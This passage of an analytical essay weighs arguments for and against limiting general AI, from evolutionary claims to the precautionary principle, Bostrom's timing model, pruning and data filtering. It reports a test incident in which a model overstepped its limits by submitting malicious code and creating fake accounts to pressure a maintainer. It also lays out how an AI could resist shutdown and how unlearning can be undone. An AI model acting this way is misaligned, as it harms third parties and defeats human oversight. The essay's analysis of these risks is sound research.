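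Eric Abelson found the same advantage over a much longer period, in 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, species with relatively large brains were much less likely to go extinct, except among the very largest animals. Abelson had earlier found that large brains are a disadvantage for mammals today, and he thinks human pressure has reversed the pattern.

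These results remove much of the contrast between what is good for an individual and what is good for its species. For most of the past 40 million years, larger brains seem to have helped carnivore species survive. Even for primates, the evidence is mixed. *Slowly but Surely* found that larger brains improve the survival of young primates, and notes that primates with larger brains also have more stable populations. The main threat to large-brained mammals now is the arrival of a far more intelligent competitor, humans. Humans could face the same threat if they ever share the world with a far more intelligent machine, but that argument is closer to Butler's than to Klotz's.

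A weaker version of Klotz's claim about mass extinctions still stands, because neither Dembitzer and colleagues nor Abelson studied any of the five greatest extinctions, and a trait that helps in ordinary times may be useless after an asteroid strike. Klotz also points out that researchers do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive the asteroid, but a study that did not measure brain size could not have found that it mattered. Some of his examples are also odd. He counts ammonites, an extinct group of shelled sea creatures, among the "behaviourally complex" victims because of how they controlled their buoyancy, which has little to do with thinking.

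### One species against many lineages

A simpler problem with the horseshoe crab comparison is that it sets one species, *Homo sapiens*, against a long series of related species, most of them extinct. A fair comparison would set one species against another, or the horseshoe crab lineage against the whole mammal lineage, which is also very old.

Klotz could answer that he is comparing traits, and that general intelligence is a recent one, but a short record gives little reason for either confidence or alarm. Every trait is recent at first, and the horseshoe crab's body plan had no better record when it was 300,000 years old. Klotz himself calls the human experiment too young to judge, though he goes on to suggest that general intelligence may do more harm than good to survival.

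Klotz also lists only lineages that have survived for a very long time. Suppose that one lineage in ten thousand lasts 400 million years, whether or not its members are intelligent. Out of a million unintelligent lineages, about a hundred would last that long, but a single intelligent lineage almost certainly would not. Klotz concedes that his sample is biased towards survivors, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long and no generally intelligent one has. This is true, but the example shows that we would expect it even if intelligence had no effect on survival.

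### Threats of a species' own making

The strongest part of Klotz's case is that people have used general intelligence to build weapons that could kill most of humanity. This point does not depend on what Klotz says about horseshoe crabs.

He goes too far in calling general intelligence the only strategy that endangers its possessor. He himself suggests that the huge antlers of the Irish elk may have become a fatal burden when conditions changed. Cyanobacteria, one of his examples of stability, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which probably poisoned many of the microbes alive at the time. Unlike cyanobacteria, people can know what they are doing, and they sometimes stop, as the United States did with biological weapons.

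Klotz's timeline can also support the opposite conclusion. Humans had general intelligence but no nuclear weapons for more than 99.9% of their history. Intelligence alone was not enough to produce those weapons, which also required accumulated knowledge, industry and rivalry between states. Klotz grants that shared knowledge can help people manage such risks, but says it spreads dangerous technology just as readily. The role of accumulated knowledge supports his argument in the case of AI, because a model trained on human writing starts with that knowledge and would not need 290,000 years to develop it.

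Only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, and Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view. He answers that no species has yet prevented its own extinction, that intelligence brings new dangers of its own, and that people seem to create risks faster than they learn to control them. The first answer has been weaker since 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

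The second is stronger than Klotz makes it. The five great extinctions fall within about 450 million years, or one every 90 million years on average. The chance of another natural one starting in any given century is then roughly one in 900,000. If general intelligence brings even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of self-destruction per century, that risk far outweighs the protection it gives against asteroids. Species also die out between great extinctions, and intelligence may help more then, as Abelson's carnivores suggest. But Klotz could well be right on the narrow question of how long a species can expect to last.

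### From animals to machines

Much of the biology does not apply to computers. Large-brained mammals are vulnerable because they breed slowly, while anyone with a trained model's weights can copy it in minutes. Klotz admits that the comparison is imperfect and that engineers might design an intelligence without the dangers of the human kind. But he argues that nobody knows how to separate the useful part of general intelligence from the harmful part, since any powerful ability to solve problems can also cause damage, whatever it is made of. Until somebody can explain how, he regards the hope for such a design as mere optimism.

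Building narrow systems is already a partial answer. A program that only predicts protein shapes offers some of the benefits without an open-ended ability to solve problems. Klotz says explicitly that his argument does not concern specialised intelligence, so his reply counts against AGI but leaves room for a great deal of other AI, including narrow tools that have dangers of their own.

Humans already have general intelligence, along with nuclear weapons and the ability to alter viruses. Whether adding general intelligence in machines would make extinction more likely depends on whether the machines would do more to create new dangers or to control existing ones. Fossils provide no evidence on this, which is another gap in the argument.

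### What survival has to do with value

General intelligence might be worth having even if Klotz is right that it shortens a species' life. Few people would give up medicine, music and mathematics to improve humanity's chances of surviving as long as the horseshoe crab, and Klotz does not ask them to. He distinguishes survival value from usefulness and from moral worth, and he accepts that understanding and beauty may be valuable however long a species lasts.

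His first reply is that people defend AGI mainly by saying it will solve urgent problems, which he regards as a claim about survival. His second is that the goods of intelligence might not outweigh the risk of extinction, and his third is that they would not cancel whatever people owed to the minds they created. The second reply is sound, since extinction would also end goods such as music. The first is weak because many of the promised benefits of AGI would improve life without affecting survival. A drug that relieves arthritis, for example, makes life better for millions of people without affecting whether humanity lasts another million years.

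A more general objection is that no fact about evolution can show what people ought to do. Philosophers often call the mistake of thinking it can the naturalistic fallacy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted a long time, but it does not follow that anybody should imitate them. In his letter, Butler predicted that people would probably be better off under the machines, and then demanded war on the machines. To get from the prediction to the demand, he needed a further premise that evolution cannot supply, such as that people should govern themselves even if it makes them less comfortable.

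Klotz says he avoids the fallacy because he does not derive any duty from the fossil record. He uses the record to attack the factual belief that general intelligence is obviously a supreme success, which other people use to support building AGI. This is a legitimate way to argue, and it works well against anyone who says AGI should be built because it is the next step in evolution, since they commit the fallacy themselves. But it weakens the case for AGI only as far as that case depends on the belief. A company that wants AGI to cure diseases or make money can accept what Klotz says about cyanobacteria and still have the same reasons to build it.

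### What Klotz concludes

He concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, and that this uncertainty creates a duty of caution. Under the precautionary principle, he argues, people who want to build AGI should have the burden of proving that its risks are manageable. He also wants research programmes and funders to explain why general intelligence is worth creating. He does not call for a ban on AGI or an end to AI research. He thinks there would be a compelling case against building AGI at all only if it turned out to be harmful on balance.

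The case for shifting the burden of proof rests mostly on the dangers people have already created for themselves, and the example of horseshoe crabs adds little to it. Klotz also leaves open what would meet the burden. He says that another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to be meaningful evidence for the value of general intelligence. No developer could meet that standard, so the burden would be a ban in practice. To stop short of a ban, he would have to accept evidence that people can gather within years, such as tests of particular systems and their safeguards.

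## The argument from precaution and the cost of holding back

Klotz asks developers to prove that AGI is manageable before they build it. He is applying the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy. Versions of the principle range from close to common sense to so strict that nobody could follow them.

### Weak and strong versions

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted a form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which adds that the measures should be cost-effective. Under the strong version, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. If nobody can rule out serious harm, people must take serious measures to prevent it, and anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity usually has to show that it is safe.

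Few people reject the weak version, but many argue as if it were false. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects examples. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Others have compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. One reply is that people are already spending heavily to build AGI, so a closer comparison would be planning to move to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Littman's objection had some force at the time, but researchers can now test safeguards on general models already on sale.

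The weak version does not specify which measures to take or how much to give up for them, so someone who accepts it could support a small research grant or a worldwide ban.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version, though it seems more definite, forbids every option, including caution, because each carries some serious risk that nobody can rule out. Keeping a new drug off the market for further tests may spare some patients a side effect and leave others to die of the disease. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, often those of whatever is new.

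The objection applies to general intelligence because a ban on AGI might prevent it from supplying a defence against some future pandemic. Nobody can rule that out, so the strong version forbids both building AGI and refusing to build it. Klotz's burden of proof has the same weakness, because he places it only on developers. A developer could just as well ask him to prove that the risks of going without AGI are manageable.

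Sunstein still accepts special precautions against catastrophes, provided that people take the precautions' downsides into account. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) also report a more practical complaint in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, that current formulations of the principle are too vague to guide decisions.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to objections of this kind in a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under certain conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

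- They have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They have little to lose by caution, because they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the threatened outcomes must be realistic. If someone has bread at home and finds a mushroom that nobody can identify, leaving the mushroom alone is sensible, because nobody knows the odds that it is poisonous, it might kill, and the bread is nearly as good. A starving person with no bread has a much harder choice. In cases that meet the conditions, the rule answers Sunstein because it forbids eating the mushroom but allows eating the bread.

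General intelligence fits some of these conditions better than others. Nobody has reliable probabilities for where it will lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think disaster is almost certain. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has put the chance that things will go well by default at 90%. Tests of particular systems provide some evidence, but not enough to settle a disagreement that wide.

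This condition may not be necessary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on the idea that people should pay more attention to worse outcomes even when they know the exact odds. On that view, better forecasts might show the case for caution to be weaker than people thought, but would not remove it.

Extinction or a permanent loss of control over machines would be unacceptable. Whether either is realistic depends on the argument about control below.

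The hardest condition to meet is that people have little to lose by holding back. General systems already do useful work, and better ones might cure diseases that nobody can treat now. A permanent limit would mean losing all these benefits, so it fails the condition unless narrower systems could supply most of them. A delay of a few months comes much closer to meeting it.

The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, in The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, pointed out that many regulations covered experiments that might accidentally produce an unusually smart laboratory animal, but none covered engineering that might lead to superhuman machines. He suggested requiring companies to assess the implications before each critical step, as researchers do before a clinical trial, because a product recall might come too late. A company that passed such a review would lose only a little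 time.

Moreno's proposal also fits a different view of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that precaution is a collection of practices, like those used in navigation, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A ship's captain slows down in fog and posts a lookout without first working out which option has the least bad worst outcome. If this is right, a proposal that fails Gardiner's conditions may still be a sensible precaution, but people have to defend it on its own merits, not just by appeal to a single precautionary principle.

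### The loss-of-control argument

The most serious harm that people cite in support of precaution is that humans might permanently lose control of the machines.

1. Developers will build systems that are highly autonomous, very general and far more competent than people.
2. Developers cannot yet make sure that such systems pursue only the goals they intend.
3. A system with other goals could often achieve more of them by stopping people from correcting it or switching it off.
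4. A system far more competent than people would be able to stop them.
5. People might never regain control.
6. Therefore, building such systems risks a permanent catastrophe, and limiting them would reduce that risk.

The claim about resisting correction can hold even if machines have no desire to live. An agent whose job is to keep a website online will fail if somebody switches the agent off, so preventing that helps it do the job. Developers can train a system to accept being switched off, but if they cannot instil other goals reliably, they may not be able to instil this one either.

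The best recent evidence on the reliability of training comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models. AISI (2026) reported in October that during a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted.

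The test conditions made this easier. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's reasoning also often treated the people it was targeting as part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its reasons for this conclusion were invalid, which counts against treating the incident as an honest mistake. In simulated repeats of the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reported similar results for models from other companies. In September, AISI had also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations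 more often than the company's earlier models.

This is good evidence that developers cannot yet make their models respect limits reliably. It is much weaker evidence that a model could escape human control, since the attack did no damage and AISI discovered it. Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed, in a consensus published in July, that there was growing evidence of abilities that undermine control, but that current abilities were still insufficient for a loss of control.

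The two findings are compatible, because one concerns what models tend to do and the other what they are able to do. But the Singapore judgement came before both the release of GPT-6 in September and AISI's account in October, and it drew on an international scientific report that was older still. It may well remain true of the models on sale in December, but it is not a finding about them.

People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to computer systems because the systems are faster and cheaper, until taking the decisions back would be too disruptive. This could happen even if no system had hidden goals or escaped, so better training would not prevent it.

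Together, these points make loss of control a realistic outcome in Gardiner's sense, but they don't establish how likely it is. That likelihood matters a great deal once people count the benefits of going ahead.

### Working out what a limit is worth

Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, today's world is worth 1, and a good outcome from general intelligence is worth *B*. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*B* on average. A permanent limit keeps today's world, so it is better only if (1 − *p*)*B* is less than 1, which means *p* must exceed 1 − 1/*B*.

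| Value of a good outcome (*B*) | Risk above which a permanent limit is better |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |

Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to limit general intelligence. Someone who thinks it would make the world a quarter better should refuse a 25% risk of catastrophe, while someone who thinks it would make the world ten times better should accept even an 85% risk.

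A delay is easier to justify than a permanent limit because it gives up only part of the benefit. Suppose that a pause for safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 10% and reduce the benefit by 5%. Going ahead at once is worth 0.80*B*. Waiting is worth 0.90 × 0.95 × *B*, or 0.855*B*, which is more for any size of *B*. With *B* at 10, a permanent limit is worth 1, going ahead is worth 8, and waiting is worth 8.55. The delay would remain worthwhile until it reduced the benefit by about 11%.

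But this depends on what people learn while they wait. If the same pause cut the risk only from 20% to 18%, it would be worth 0.82 × 0.95 × *B*, or 0.779*B*, and going ahead at once would be better. Advocates of delay therefore have to say what research would happen during the pause and why it would make the systems safer.

The sums also allow for only two outcomes of going ahead, although a world in which a few companies held most of the power might be worse than today's without being as catastrophic as extinction. They fix the value of today's world at 1 for ever, but dangers such as nuclear war could lower it and narrower tools could go on raising it. They assume that a limit works, but competing countries might not keep to one. The figures for the risk, before and after a delay, are invented, and nobody can measure it at present.

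Another assumption is that a gamble is as good as its average outcome. Someone who wants to give more weight to the worse outcomes, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* recommends, could square the chance of success before multiplying it by *B*. With *B* at 10, a permanent limit would then be better once the risk exceeded about 68%, instead of 90%. With *B* at 1.25, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 11%. The case for the delay would also become stronger, since the delay would be worthwhile even if it lost up to 21% of the benefit. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, but the example shows that attitudes to risk can affect the conclusion as much as estimates of it.

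The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A company that gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk will want to go ahead in some cases where waiting would be better for humanity as a whole.

### The lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI, has since made the fullest case against waiting long to build superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as people who call for a ban often do. The surgery may kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

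In his simplest model, he counts only the remaining years of life of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A good outcome is therefore worth 1,400 ÷ 40, or 35, times as much as today's world. By the formula above, launching superintelligence would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was higher than 1 − 1/35, or about 97%.

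The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. That is still a far greater risk than most people would accept from any other technology.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any adjustment for how people value the future. Each column is for a different initial risk of catastrophe.

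| Yearly fall in the risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall in risk is relative, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk while people continue to die.

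A short formula explains these figures. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

He sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but roughly the same share of people would die before the launch.

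One of his inputs overstates the harm of waiting. The 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. His model uses 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are far from old age. Under his formula, a death rate of 0.8% means waiting until the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then several years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise slowly as people aged, but not enough over a few years to restore the original result.

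The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people also value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If, in addition, life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. Bostrom presents such changes as checks that leave the general pattern intact, and they mostly do when safety research moves faster. But anyone who expects it to go slowly can get almost any answer from the model by adjusting a preference that no experiment can settle.

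The comparison with surgery has limits too. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. Bostrom acknowledges that someone who is old or very ill has less to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child has time to wait for better odds. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since they tend to die sooner. That may be so, but it does not give them, or anybody acting for them, the right to risk the child's life. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, either, whereas surgeons have decades of experience with bypass operations.

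The largest gap in Bostrom's model is that it deliberately gives no weight to people who are not yet born, although extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. His earlier work put their interests first. He says he left that perspective for later work, and a reply under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, apparently his own, adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so his approach is closer to ordinary politics than it may sound. But governments do plan for the next few generations, which the model also ignores.

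In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) looked for how much risk would be acceptable for humanity as a whole, and was surprised that "a few percent" could easily be a rational gamble. Binder found it worrying that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. Bostrom's 97% is an extreme case of this, since his model adds up the interests of individuals who each want to live longer.

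Häggström, however, disagrees with Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. At 58, he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. Because this fear concerns his own survival, he can reject Bostrom's conclusion without appealing to future generations, as long as he thinks the risk is high and waiting could reduce it.

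Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a system capable of AGI exists, then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before putting it to full use. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once such a system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them.

This would limit general intelligence, but only late and briefly. It assumes that people can keep the finished system contained while they study it, which the AISI incident makes less certain. It also assumes that the company or government that finishes first will be willing to wait. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves the leader little time for extra safety work.

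He lists many ways an earlier pause could backfire. If it comes too soon and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful developers or to exempt military programmes. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving, so that progress is dangerously abrupt when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent, because there will always be a reason to put off a frightening decision for another year. These are only possibilities, but a plan for a pause should address them, for instance by setting in advance the conditions for ending it.

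He accepts that specialised AI might slow ageing by 90%, a concession that helps the other side more than he acknowledges. If people became confident that this or another advance would soon do so, waiting 50 years for safer AI would cause no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. Much of his case for hurrying therefore depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can slow ageing this much, and he does not estimate how likely that is.

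### Resilience instead of restriction

Bostrom accepts that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and argues about when to launch it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt this premise. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly no matter how quickly the models improve.

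Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A model may be excellent at planning, but it cannot move money or run a factory unless people give it the means. They would control AI as engineers control other hazardous machinery, with monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions, so that safety does not depend on the machine having the right goals. This is an objection to the claim that a far more competent system could stop people from correcting it.

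They think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, which counts against calculations like those above. They want policies that help across a wide range of futures, and their main proposal is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email often contains nothing to show whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse thieves will not work very well. Email filters and checks by banks can stop the fraud whether a model or a person wrote the email.

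Opponents of restriction argue that it could make matters worse. If only a few companies may build powerful models, a flaw in one model affects everybody who depends on it, and those companies gain the concentrated power that critics of AI fear. Enforcement would also become harder and more intrusive as such models became cheaper to build.

Capabilities have advanced quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, as scores on the index of freelance projects show. This is consistent with their argument, which separates the speed of invention from the speed of adoption, and Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees fits their view rather well. But resilience takes time to build. If an ability that was almost absent one year is widely available the next, criminals may start using it before banks and hospitals have adapted.

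The AISI incident supports both sides. The weakness was partly an ordinary engineering fault, and AISI has since improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor would advise. Yet the incident happened at an institute set up to test dangerous abilities. Businesses with less expertise will probably make worse mistakes when they give permissions to agents.

Resilience is also less useful against extinction. A city can rebuild after a fire and a bank can repay fraud victims, but after an extinction no institution would be left to repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a dangerously unreliable system would fail in small ways first, and people would stop trusting it long before it controlled anything important. That argument works if people can see the small failures and act on them. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring may become more difficult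 when models give invalid justifications for what they do.

People can pursue resilience and limits together. The Singapore group made resilience a separate research priority in 2026 because incidents kept growing despite prevention, and it continued its work on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentration still affects which limits to choose. A ceiling that applied equally to every developer would leave many independent companies in business, while a rule that gave a few companies the sole right to build general systems would reduce the danger from those systems but increase the danger from concentration.

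## Limiting how many things a system can do

Limiting how many things a system can do would sacrifice little if narrow systems could do the same jobs as general ones, but for many jobs the strongest systems are general. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. A company that wants a model for one field usually takes a general one and trains it further on that field. This may be only a convenience, since one expensive model can then serve many customers. But if a system can become very good at mathematics only through broad training, limiting its breadth would also limit how good it could get at mathematics.

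### Learning a narrow skill from narrow data

Michaud and colleagues, who work at MIT, studied this with an artificial task that they could control completely. A network receives a row of bits (ones and zeros) and has to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Nobody tells it which positions count. A few extra bits act as switches that select the subtask. In a tiny version with two switches, A and B, and the four bits 1 0 1 1, the answers might be:

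| Switches on | Positions that count | Ones in those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st and 2nd | 1 | Odd |
| B | 3rd and 4th | 2 | Even |
| A and B | All four | 3 | Odd |

When both switches are on, the network has to do a composite task. Anyone who can do the two simple subtasks can work out the composite answer from them, because an odd number plus an even number is odd.

The real experiment used 64 bits and four simple subtasks with four positions each, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion to choose 16. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, because the missing bit is as likely to be a one as a zero.

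When the training data included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it, although they saw at least as many examples of it. The successful networks probably learned it by working out the four simple answers in one layer and combining them in the next, so they never had to find 16 positions at once. Of 40 networks with only one hidden layer, 19 succeeded, and learning was much slower.

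If real skills build on one another like this, a developer may have to train a system on much more than its intended job. Michaud and colleagues stress that their task is contrived and that they do not know how strong the effect is elsewhere. Narrow training works in many fields, and they mention self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a huge collection of text. Aguirre, however, thinks that driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world, though he notes that fairly small systems can drive reasonably well. Both may be right, since a car can learn to stay in its lane from driving data alone but may need wider knowledge to recognise that a mattress on the roof of the van ahead is about to come off.

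The experiment is also weaker evidence for breadth than it first seems, because all the extra training data came from parts of the composite task. It shows that networks may need the component skills, not that they need unrelated ones. A model for drafting contracts has to learn English and some arithmetic, but it probably doesn't need virology.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If a skill does require broad training, a developer could train a general model, keep the part that does the job and discard the rest. In pruning, the developer deletes neurons, the small units that make up a network, starting with those the wanted task needs least, and then trains the network further to repair the damage. In distillation, a new, smaller network learns to imitate the large one's probabilities, which contain more information than its final answers. If the large network gives a handwritten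 digit an 85% chance of being a 4 and a 14% chance of being a 9, the small one learns that the two digits look alike.

Pruning is harder when skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested for this by training networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then trying to keep one family while deleting the other. The two often shared neurons. Even after the heaviest pruning that preserved the wanted family, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted one. The amount of overlap varied with the network's random initial weights. They got better results by first training the network on the wanted family alone, with a penalty that shrank the weights of whole neurons towards zero unless the family needed them. After that, they could not recover the unwanted family at any level of pruning.

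They then tried more realistic material. In one experiment, they wanted a small network that could classify handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. For a network of a given size, pruning a large network took fewer training examples than distilling one or training from scratch. Only pruning could consistently reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons.

For language models, the narrow job was predicting Python programs. The researchers pruned a roughly one-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and compared the results with small models trained from scratch and others distilled from an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Again, pruning gave the best performance for a given size and amount of data. But after moderate repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that mattered least for Python. The model's skill at Python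 seems to be spread through the network, or at least the researchers' method could not find distinct "Python neurons" to keep.

Michaud and colleagues did not test their image and language models on anything outside the narrow task, which is the measurement that matters most for limiting what a system can do. The small Python model may have lost its knowledge of history and chemistry, or it may have kept much of it. Their pruning method was simple, and they acknowledge that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. But the results from the parity networks are a reason not to assume that a smaller model has lost every skill its developer did not want.

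Pruning and distillation start from a general model, so somebody has to build one first. The same is true of proposals to train narrow systems using a general AI that takes no actions of its own. These methods can reduce the number of general systems in use, which may be worth doing, but they cannot prevent general intelligence from arising.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for strong narrow systems depend on what makes a model general. If its generality comes from many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to copy the ones they need into a small system. If it comes from a single method of solving problems, a narrow system may need most of what makes the large one general. Lu and colleagues' finding that many abilities depended on in-context learning is evidence for a single method. AlphaFold's success shows that at least some hard problems can be solved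 without such a method.

### Keeping a subject out of a model

A more modest aim is to remove knowledge of one dangerous subject from a general model and leave the rest intact. In data filtering, the developer removes the subject from the training text so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. It flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, and fewer than 10% of the training documents were flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the final phase and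 kept the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that phase's data was removed. The second program used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so ordinary multiple-choice scores would have been misleading. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

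They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that trains a finished model on both harmless and hazardous text. The training keeps the network's internal activity the same on harmless text but pushes it in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, so that the model can no longer use what it knows about hazardous subjects. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods worked about equally well.

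The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further, as anyone can do after downloading a model's weights. The effect of circuit breaking soon wore off, even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology. The filtered models still resisted this kind of retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. This fits the finding that speech models relearned a lost language faster than they learned a new one. Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than erase it, whereas a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover.

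This protection has limits. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do that could easily continue. They think an attacker would struggle most to find good material, because the biological, chemical and cybersecurity question sets from which they took their test cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and weak for their size, so a leading model might recover a missing subject more easily by reasoning from what it has learned.

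A filtered model can also use information it is given. The filtered models answered well when the researchers included the relevant scientific abstract with a question. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of the information its developer left out, although a person with the same search tool could find it too. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

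This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted database only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The limit would then hinder those researchers very little.

Filtering works less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. In some studies, filtering out toxic text made models easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special information to be abusive, while the steps of a laboratory procedure appear in only a few documents. If so, developers can filter out a body of facts but not a tendency to deceive people or resist correction.

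In the consensus from the Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also treat data filtering as longer-lasting than unlearning. They call filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a downloadable model, and they list reliable unlearning as something researchers still have to develop.

### Hacking skills in a general model

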